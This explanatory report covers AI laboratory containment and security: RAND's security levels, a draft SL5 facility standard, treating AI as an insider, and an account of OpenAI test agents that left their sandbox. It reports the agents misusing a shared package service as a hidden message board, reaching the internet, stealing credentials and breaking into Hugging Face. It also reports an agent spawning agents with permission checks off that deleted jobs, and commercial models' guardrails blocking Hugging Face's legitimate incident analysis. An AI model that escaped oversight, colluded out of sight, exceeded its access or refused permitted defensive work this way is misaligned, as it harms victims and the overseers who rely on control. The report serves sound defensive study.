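# Containing a misbehaving AI in a restricted facility and keeping unauthorised observers out

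## What is being contained, and who is being kept out

A restricted system is an AI model that only named people or organisations may run, inspect or know about. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind restrict models during testing, and sometimes permanently, because a model is unusually good at something dangerous or has already misbehaved. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on laboratory security, lists the riskier kinds. Some are ordinary models whose safeguards researchers have removed to measure what the models can do. Others are model organisms, which researchers train to cheat or deceive in order to study that behaviour.

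The boundary around a restricted system is meant to contain the system and keep out unauthorised observers. Containment means keeping the system from acting on anything outside the environment its operators gave it. An unauthorised observer is anyone who sees or uses the system, or learns protected facts about it, without permission. Laboratories have long planned for theft, but planning for systems breaking out is newer. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) placed "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems" alongside the usual risk of theft.

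A measure that keeps outsiders away from a model can do little to contain the model, and vice versa. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on how much data can leave its systems, meant to protect model weights from non-state attackers. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, so a cap on outgoing traffic makes copying them slow and conspicuous. The cap does little to restrain a model that is already running inside and has outbound access (any network path to machines beyond its environment), because the commands for attacking another company's server may take up only a few kilobytes. Similarly, a well-sealed sandbox (an isolated computer environment for testing a model) can contain the model without stopping a contractor with a working password from reaching the same model elsewhere. Blocking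 all outbound traffic by default, as Anthropic did on its computing clusters during a security drive that began in April 2026, is one of the few measures that helps with both problems.

### What can get out

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft rulebook for the highest grade of protection, lists the assets to guard: the models themselves, the research and software behind them, and their inputs and outputs. The operator of a restricted system must also control who can run the model and keep secret that it exists or has misbehaved. Most losses of these kinds cannot be undone, though some can be stopped once discovered.

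The weights are the first thing to protect. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a non-profit American research organisation, explained that they hold the combined product of the training data, computing power and research. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Nobody can recall the weights once they have been copied. The thief can also remove the safety training, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft standard, pointed out in a talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

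RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights had leaked irretrievably, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both can be true if a leak by someone who was allowed to hold the weights doesn't count as theft. Neither is very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-end state operations they knew of had never become public.

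The ability to run a model is different, because an operator can withdraw it. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few workers at data-labelling contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company cut the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, but that Mythos Preview had been reachable for roughly two weeks by then. No weights left Anthropic, though the workers kept any answers they had already saved.

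Those answers are also valuable to rivals, who can train a model on them to copy part of the original's ability, a technique called distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's digest of the company's 186-page document, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it uses at least about 10,000 transcripts and makes the copy measurably better at high-risk work such as coding, cyber-offence or biology. The company's main defence is to shorten and paraphrase the model's visible reasoning before customers see it, but the company says this is "not yet highly robust" against people trying to get round it. Test logs need at least as much care as outputs, since a single transcript can be enough for a newspaper story, and logs can also show what the model attempted and how its keepers tried to stop it.

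Research methods are harder to guard than weights, which is partly why RAND left them out of its study. An engineer can remember an architecture, and many more people need to know it than need access to the weights. Thiergart said some research secrets amount to a couple of lines of code, and mentioned a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent such leaks, and a conversation or a visible screen may be enough to cause one. The employer can go to court afterwards, but the competitor will still have the information.

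The model's existence can also be a secret. Mythos Preview became public knowledge in March 2026, before Anthropic had meant to announce it, because of a misconfigured publishing system. Once a restricted system has acted on somebody else's servers, the laboratory also no longer controls who learns of its misbehaviour first. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

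A company can also choose to reveal this kind of secret without losing much. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its Mythos models, which it did not plan to release (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Outsiders learned roughly how capable it was but gained no way to run it.

### Who is looking

Unauthorised observers want different things, and what they want decides which of these losses the laboratory should expect.

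Reporters want a fact they can publish, and they can get one from a document left in a public place or a talkative member of staff, without access to the model. Hobbyists want to use the model. In April 2026 SiliconANGLE (2026) described an online forum group that had been running Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cyberattacks, after getting in with the login of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. (This may be the same episode as the data-labelling case above, though the two accounts differ on the details.) Protesters want attention or a halt to the work, and they usually turn up in person. Hiscott and Hendrycks noted nationwide protests against data centres in the United States in July 2026. Most of the technical controls don't help against protesters, who aren't trying to get the model's weights or logs.

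Contractors' staff are hard to classify because they have some permission to be there, but how far it extends is open to question. About 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic conceded a malicious actor could probably have been hired at one of those vendors before April 2026. Most of these workers presumably had no malicious intent, but an operator that doesn't know who they are can't tell how many are spies.

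Disloyal employees start with far better access than outsiders, so outsiders try to use them. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target company. States are behind some of these attempts. Thiergart and colleagues plan against an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise ahead of anything public. Such an attacker wants to steal or sabotage the weights and methods, and above all to go unnoticed. A laboratory may never find out that a spy has succeeded, whereas it usually finds out about a reporter's success the next morning.

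Other people have a claim to see what is inside. Outside evaluators, independent bodies that a laboratory admits to test a model or investigate an incident, do some of the same things as intruders. A staff member of one such body, METR, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. This was an evaluation because the company had permitted it. Regulators may have a legal claim that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Whistleblowers are the hardest to distinguish from intruders by technical means, because an employee who reports a danger to an authority and one who sells documents to a competitor may open the same files with the same login. An access log does not record why they opened the files or who received them. Treating all these people as intruders will keep out some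 of those best placed to notice that containment has failed.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of how strong such a boundary should be uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. The scale's details have aged, but laboratories, critics and standard-writers still use its vocabulary. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 routes to a model's weights in nine groups. The routes include stolen passwords, unpatched software, tampered equipment, bribed staff, an armed break-in and a military takeover. Experts then scored each route's feasibility from 1 to 5 for each of five classes of attacker. RAND generally assigned the defence against a route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route.

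| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
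| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on data output, no personal devices near the weights, four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The 38 routes are largely independent, so spending on software defences does not make up for a weak door or an extra copy of the weights on a forgotten server. Probably only state-level attackers can use eight of them, and a company that plans only for criminals may have overlooked those eight. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, and RAND warned that they are among the biggest risks for a laboratory that has stopped at SL2.

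The experts largely agreed on the lower security levels but not on the upper ones. A few thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues now aim to make it an option by 2028 or 2029, partly through rules for the building.

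Published estimates of where laboratories fall on the scale are informed guesses rather than audit results. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some much lower. The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gave a similar picture. It reported that Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, and guessed that OpenAI was slightly above it. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, with a few measures at Anthropic at or near SL4.

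Even an SL3 rating may be generous. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, but Anthropic's August 2026 document claims protection only against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and well-equipped states, and Anthropic added that no leading developer meets that higher bar. The scale also measures only the security of the weights, so a laboratory could reach SL4 and still have the name of a secret model leak to the press.

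### The system as an insider

An insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it or lets others use it. RAND's examples were people, but security planners have since extended the idea to the AI, because a model that works inside a laboratory reads the code, starts jobs on the computing clusters and uses credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a person or program may use a system). Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo on AI in American government agencies, reduces the official definition of insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and an action that does harm, knowingly or not. Since carelessness is enough, a security team can apply the test without first settling whether a model has intentions. Most of the existing rules, however, refer to "a person" or to "personnel", and Apollo Research argues that programmes built on them may therefore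 miss AI models.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident at the company that closely fits the definition. An employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, an open-ended assignment on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff discovered the agents because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

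Nothing in that story crossed the outer boundary, which is the main difficulty with treating containment as a wall. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists the eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considers. In one, a model copies itself out of the company. In another, it keeps running inside without authorisation. Several more involve quiet sabotage, such as poisoning the training data of later models or weakening safety research. Anthropic argues that it would catch a model attempting either of the first two. thezvi is unconvinced, noting that the company discovered its models' July break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a retrospective review. The criticism is fair, although those break-ins took place in an outside evaluator's environment and not on Anthropic's own systems.

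Only some defences against human insiders carry over to models. Thiergart and colleagues would vet staff by interviewing candidates and their referees, and bind them with confidentiality agreements and restrictions on later employment. These measures don't apply to a model, which has no referees or later employer. Close monitoring and requiring a second person to approve dangerous operations work on both kinds of insider. Operators can also expose a model to the same temptation thousands of times before granting it access, which they could not do with a person, though the results are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. The draft standard calls misaligned AI "a distinct form of insider threat" but does not yet include measures specific to it, on the reasoning that defences against states largely overlap with those against misaligned AI. Thiergart does not expect any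 design to hold a superhuman system indefinitely, but thinks strong containment gives operators more time.

Laboratories have gone furthest in monitoring. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as revised in October 2026, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". Coverage was uneven in August, according to that month's figures. One automated monitor checked every extended-reasoning output from the company's common agent tools, while another sampled just 0.2% of the remaining internal traffic involving tool use. At the end of the month, Anthropic reported that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

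## A building designed to keep observers out

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, now at version 0.1, is the fullest public design for a building that could hold a restricted system. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025 and brings together security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. Its 43 controls, in ten families, range from doors to chip procurement and cover only what a laboratory has to arrange years ahead. The group wants a laboratory that has made these preparations to be able to reach full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to.

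An ordinary data centre certificate would not serve the same purpose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains leading AI models, and found that none was designed for such a site. Conventional defences monitor the traffic entering and leaving a site, but most of the traffic in a training cluster passes between its own machines, too fast for the usual inspection tools. Training runs also save regular checkpoints so that work can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, and the existing standards do too little to protect these copies. They also rarely require enough shielding against stray signals, except at classified sites. The foundation recommended keeping the existing standards and adding requirements for AI. A month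 later, Thiergart and colleagues added such requirements to SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls.

They based the building on ICD 705, a 2010 directive that sets the American rules for rooms in which staff may handle the most closely held classified intelligence. They keep much of the construction, but the rooms protect model weights and related secrets instead of classified information. The company grants clearances instead of the government, and its chief security officer or site security manager, rather than a government office, certifies that the room meets the rules.

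### From the fence to the racks

A visitor would first come to a fence, then to a controlled entrance to the building, then to a controlled area around the sensitive rooms. ICD 705 calls this security in depth. No single layer has to stop a determined intruder, as long as someone is likely to notice him before he reaches the sensitive rooms. These layers would probably stop most protesters and curious hobbyists. The rooms themselves have sensors on every entrance and motion detectors inside. Under ICD 705, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is lying open, or within 15 if staff have locked it in approved containers. A hall of running servers is presumably closer to material lying open.

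The visitor next enters a vestibule, a small space between two interlocking doors, where he must prove his identity in more than one way while sensors check that he is alone. The vestibule is meant to stop people from following an employee through an open door or using a borrowed badge. Thiergart and colleagues want one at every entrance and exit of the protected area. SP 800-53 treats vestibules as an optional extra for controlled sites. A vestibule can't stop an authorised employee from leaving with a secret he has memorised.

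Beyond the second door is a Red Zone, the only kind of place where anyone may store or process protected information. A Black Zone has no network path to that information and can be in the same building, so a laboratory could have ordinary offices down the corridor. Any computer that can reach protected information over the network must also be in a Red Zone, even if it is a researcher's terminal in a different city from the weights, so nobody can log in from home or a hotel.

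The shell of a Red Zone follows ICD 705 closely. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping from outside. Pipes, cables and air ducts must not leave gaps in it. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block light and radio signals. These measures protect against nearby microphones, long-range cameras and intruders entering through the ceiling.

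Computer circuits also give off faint radio signals, and a computer's power consumption rises and falls with the work it is doing, so a well-equipped listener may be able to recover information without touching the machine. Governments have long protected against this under the code name TEMPEST. Thiergart and colleagues ask for radio shielding around the whole Red Zone and equipment that smooths its power supply, preferably built in during construction. The racks that process the most sensitive models would get a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across a wide band of frequencies. This is partly for containment, because an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions. Nobody has shown that a leading model can do this from inside a data centre, and the group has not settled whether the racks need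 the full 100 decibels.

Experts disagree about how much of this is worth paying for. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect research secrets, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 specialists. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielding and soundproofing were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world thought them essential against states. The two groups may have seen different attacks, since people who have spent their careers on criminal hackers would have had little reason to encounter eavesdropping from a van.

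### Who may enter, and with what

Thiergart and colleagues sort every job at the laboratory into five sensitivity levels, according to how close it brings someone to the models and the systems that protect them. Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire based on the one for American government clearances. But the company can check the answers only against sources a private firm can legally use. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People at the upper levels also have to report foreign contacts and travel plans.

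Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must always be inside. Everyone else, including staff one level down and cooling engineers, needs a top-level escort at all times, and the company logs what they do. The same rules would presumably apply to outside evaluators, unless the laboratory gave them their own secure room. Two people must also approve operations on the weights, and at least one of them must be a top-level custodian. To misuse the weights, an insider would therefore need an accomplice or a colleague who approves requests without reading them.

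The draft bans phones and all other wireless devices from Red Zones, along with cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. Everything that remains has to use a cable. The ban guards against colleagues photographing screens and spies using someone else's phone as a microphone. It also removes equipment that a misbehaving model could use to reach a network. Enforcement depends on searches and habit, and it will be difficult to keep every smartwatch out for years.

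### A network inside the walls

The machines in the Red Zones share a network that can span several sites but has no connection to the internet or the company's other systems. Each line between sites passes through two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive systems out of a Red Zone must also run through a hardened conduit with alarms, even when the data is encrypted. ICD 705 rooms need this only for unencrypted data. The group is unsure whether even these precautions can protect a long-distance line from a state.

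An isolated laboratory still needs training data, software and spare parts, and an attacker can hide something in any of them. Incoming data waits in a separate staging area, where automated tools scan for poisoned training examples and text meant to hijack a model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. This screening is probably the weakest part of the design for containment, because a model that has taken in hostile instructions is already inside all of the facility's barriers.

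The weights sit behind a further boundary, in a weight enclave. This is an isolated part of the network within a single facility, and it also contains the machines that need direct access to the weights to train, run, modify or study the model. Only tested and cryptographically signed code can run there, and nobody can write programs on the spot. Research experiments that a model designs and carries out run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges, so any malicious code the model wrote would run on separate machines from those that hold its weights.

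Even inside the enclave, the design limits the computers' access to data. AI chips sit in host machines that feed them data, and a host can normally read much of the data on its chips. The draft calls for chips that decrypt data internally, block the host from reading it, and possibly erase their secrets if someone tampers with them. Current products provide less protection. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's processor for part of it, and commercial designs are not meant to resist someone with physical access to the hardware.

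### The speed limit

The enclave must let some data out, or nobody could use the model. Thiergart and colleagues use hardware to cap the outbound data rate, whatever the software on either side does. The time needed to send a file out is its size divided by that rate, so the cap delays theft of the weights far longer than it delays the model's answers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that the cap is 1 megabit (a million bits) per second. Copying them would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. On an ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second, it would take about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. The slower line still carries about 20,000 words of English text per second, which is plenty for a team of researchers reading answers.

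| What leaves the enclave | Invented size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 2 terabytes | about 185 days | about 4.4 hours |
| A compressed copy of the weights | 500 gigabytes | about 46 days | about 1.1 hours |
| 10,000 saved transcripts | 200 megabytes | about 27 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| One research secret | 10 kilobytes | 0.08 seconds | under a thousandth of a second |

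The cap's great advantage over most security measures is that it works even if nobody catches the thief. But 185 days is not very long for an attacker who, on the group's own assumptions, may spend years on the operation. Stretching the same theft to ten years would require a cap of about 50 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a 1990s modem. In practice a thief could not use the whole line, because the laboratory's own traffic would be on it and somebody should be comparing the totals. The rate still matters a good deal, but the draft leaves it open because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the laboratory has in mind. The group suggests ways to live with a low rate, such as removing the model's visible reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending summaries of results. Anything too big for the line has to travel on encrypted drives, which may make it impractical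 to train one model across several sites.

The last two rows of the table show where the method fails. The 10,000 transcripts that Anthropic estimates would be enough for distillation could be sent out in under half an hour. A 10-kilobyte research secret, equivalent to a few pages of text and code, could be sent in less than a tenth of a second. No cap that lets researchers read the model's answers could prevent this. Even at modem speed, sending the secret would take only about a second and a half.

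Secrets of that size need a different defence, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation, which means dividing the research so that few people, or none, know all of it. At the lower levels of their scale, this means little more than sharing secrets only with the teams that need to know them. At the top level, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the secrets from home, and the benchmark includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. The building's soundproofing and phone ban stop many small leaks, but their experts worried most about people, and a researcher can still reveal secrets at a conference far from the building.

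### RAND's narrower building

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a building that would do much less, only running models that have finished training. Data would cross its internal boundaries through data diodes, which physically limit traffic to one direction, and engineers would check the most critical components with mathematical proofs. The owner would have to accept limited connectivity, restricted physical access and software that doesn't change. RAND recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not present them as a model for the whole industry.

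Comer and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation. They listed the steps an AI data centre has to perform, then removed every step and feature they could. Their design had fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight limits on what anyone could bring in. Users would have to accept delays and periods when the service is unavailable. Comer and Young saw limited benefit in the usual method of adding controls to a general-purpose data centre.

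In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. It now believes that proven technology is enough to start building, while Thiergart and colleagues are still waiting for better chips. The two positions are compatible if most of the difficulty comes from research. A laboratory developing a model changes its code all day and needs many people close to the weights, while a centre that only uses the model to answer questions doesn't have to do either. RAND's design looks better for a restricted system that is finished and dangerous only if lost. It would suit a misbehaving model less well if investigators had to keep writing new tools to find out what was wrong with it.

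### The case against the building

Researchers would complain first that the building slowed their work, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted largely agreed that it would. The experts also generally accepted the need for strict measures, but they disagreed about whether protecting the secrets justified slower research. Restricting what teams can share is particularly harmful to AI research because progress often comes from combining ideas across teams. Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the harm by letting researchers test new code outside the enclaves without full human review, and by keeping lower-risk models out of the enclaves altogether. A laboratory could then impose the strictest rules on one or two systems without affecting most of its staff. This would work less well if the most dangerous model were also the one everybody used to write code.

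Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager declares that the building meets the rules, though their employer has usually spent a great deal of money on it and wants to move in. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's promise to publish arguments for the safety of its models: "They decide what is a good argument." Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether self-certification gives any real assurance compared with a government's approval. It probably gives some, because a written checklist is harder to fake than a general promise. But a laboratory could invite outside inspectors without waiting for better chips or a new building. Until one does, a claim to have reached SL5 will rest mostly on trust.

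Timing is a harder problem. Builders can't easily add shielding to a finished hall, and chipmakers have to design security features in before manufacture. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but the standard's main use is to protect a laboratory that is close to automating its own research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) treats AI that could do the work of large, top-tier research teams as plausible by early 2027. In May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the one to two years in which powerful AI might arrive. If that is right, the full building will open after the system it was meant for has arrived. A laboratory could build something like RAND's narrower centre first, though that would protect the finished model and not the research.

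Sceptics doubt that any private company can keep out a determined state. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists protecting model weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in AI security, and suggests that special hardware could help. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, argues for a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities. Laboratories have not claimed that they can keep out a determined state. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes the policy behind ASL-3, a security standard that Anthropic first applied to a model in May 2025. That policy excludes insiders working for a state from the standard's scope.

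The sceptics' argument is strongest on staff vetting. A company can't search intelligence files to find out whether an applicant works for a foreign service, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that it may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. The sceptics' argument is weaker on theft over a network, where a physical cap slows a state's hackers as much as any others. A building that fails against the most capable states could still keep out reporters, protesters, criminals and most disloyal employees, who are far more numerous.

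### What laboratories have put in place

Laboratories already use some of these measures. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and a rule that staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were still preliminary. The permitted rate was not yet low enough to protect the weights on its own, and the system relied partly on detecting and blocking unusual traffic. The limits had the unexpected benefit of making engineers find out what data was leaving and why. Practice elsewhere in the industry was looser at about that time. Thiergart mentioned in her 2025 talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, where no enclave can protect them.

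Anthropic has built a prototype of the isolated network. Its *Previous goals* (2026) records a plan from February for a small mock research environment with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The company postponed the first phase in May to do more ordinary security work, and reported in October that the phase was broadly finished. Most of the effort went into running real workloads in isolation to see how much productivity was lost, but the October update gives no figures. Anthropic set the physical controls aside in favour of other work. It has begun using other controls from the project, and plans to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

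The vestibules, shielded rooms and five levels of clearance are still proposals in a first draft. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief, among others, for their help, but this does not commit either company to building anything. Official guidance is at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft from the US standards agency NIST, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building and the staff to a separate initiative. Anthropic added a physical security goal in October, with a target date of July 2027, as it began to expand its own data centres.

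## Test agents that left their sandbox: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Fences, vestibules and staff clearances would not have stopped them, because the agents left through a software service that OpenAI had deliberately given them. The episode is unusually well documented. OpenAI published a technical report in late August, after Hugging Face had published two accounts of its own. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

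### The intended design

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a flag, a piece of secret data that proves it broke in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and left out the system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. A test with these safeguards on would largely have measured the safeguards, but without them containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

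The attack involved two models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with hard problems and to work with other agents. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model.

Each agent worked in its own container, a packaged environment with its own files and programs, and separate controls limited which machines the container could contact. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate with one another. Because they had to install software, OpenAI gave them one controlled path, an internal service that fetched software packages from public sources, stored copies and supplied them to the agents. This is ordinary practice, and safer than letting tens of thousands of containers contact public sites themselves.

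OpenAI had separated the agents from one another and from the internet, but their containers all shared this service, and many used the same credential for it. The service did not keep its users apart, so an agent could see traces of what others were fetching and leave notes for them without exploiting any flaw. The service also needed an internet connection, so an agent able to misdirect it had outbound access even though its own container had none. It kept running after each test ended, so notes and stolen credentials were still there when the next agents arrived.

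### Warnings from May to July

Agents began misusing the service during training, well before the July test. On May 8, according to OpenAI, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent attacked the service to try to reach the internet. It failed, but found that it could store a file there. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note asking whether anyone had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service gradually became a message board.

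On May 26, agents used a flaw in the service to reach the internet for the first time. Around the same date, an internal OpenAI team noticed instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. Also on May 26, agents in separate research used leaked user credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's own platform. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that relay to the July attack, but the relay shows that the agents could reach Hugging Face six weeks before the attack.

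In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) worked out from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference that the company began training the highly persistent research model on June 11. The new model had access to the same service, and so to the messages earlier models had left there.

By June 26 agents had administrator control of the service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

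This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because the responders already had most of the important facts. They may have let the run continue because ExploitGym is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert about hacking looked like the test working. A laboratory that runs such tests needs a way to recognise hacking it didn't ask for. In this case the target should have been enough, since nobody had asked the agents to attack OpenAI's own network.

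The agents' traffic eventually overloaded the service, which went down late on July 4. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version early on July 6. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Cyber tests resumed on July 7.

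OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with each other, though the responders to the June alert had seen both. So the company fixed the flaw it had found but left in place the arrangement that had made it useful. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came up.

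### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents also set up a new message board on July 8, and more than 50 of them were using it within hours. On July 9 an agent broke out of its container into the surrounding virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls worked as intended and refused the connection, but the agent then got out through the shared service.

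Once on the internet, agents took over a test application that a cloud company's customer had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. On July 10, an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

The attack on Hugging Face's own machines began early on July 11. At 04:38 UTC, an agent exploited flaws in how the platform processed uploaded data and got a production server to return some of its secrets. At 16:07 an agent ran its first command on one of the servers, and in under 13 hours the agents went from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access to several clusters. Before Hugging Face stopped them, they had run code on 41 workers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging. On July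 13 they also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached a released product.

The attack did little harm to Hugging Face's customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the benchmark or a similar one. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform. It still rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to *SEC536*, a course description from SANS, a security training organisation.

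The attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face cut it off. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and all 11 agents that Wijk and colleagues list as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that an external process killed them but don't know which one. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

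Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts, when a pattern across several alerts revealed the agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Other victims should expect the same obstacle. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. It advises having such a model ready before an incident, which also avoids sending stolen credentials to an outside provider during the investigation.

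Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and, on July 16, to the public. It knew that autonomous agents were responsible but not whose they were.

### How OpenAI found out

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then OpenAI's agents had been out of Hugging Face's systems for four days, but agents were still causing trouble inside OpenAI. These agents had taken administrator control of the rebuilt service on July 13, and some of the stolen key material was still in its storage, where any agent could read it. On July 19 agents running on a different unreleased model found this material and used it to regain control.

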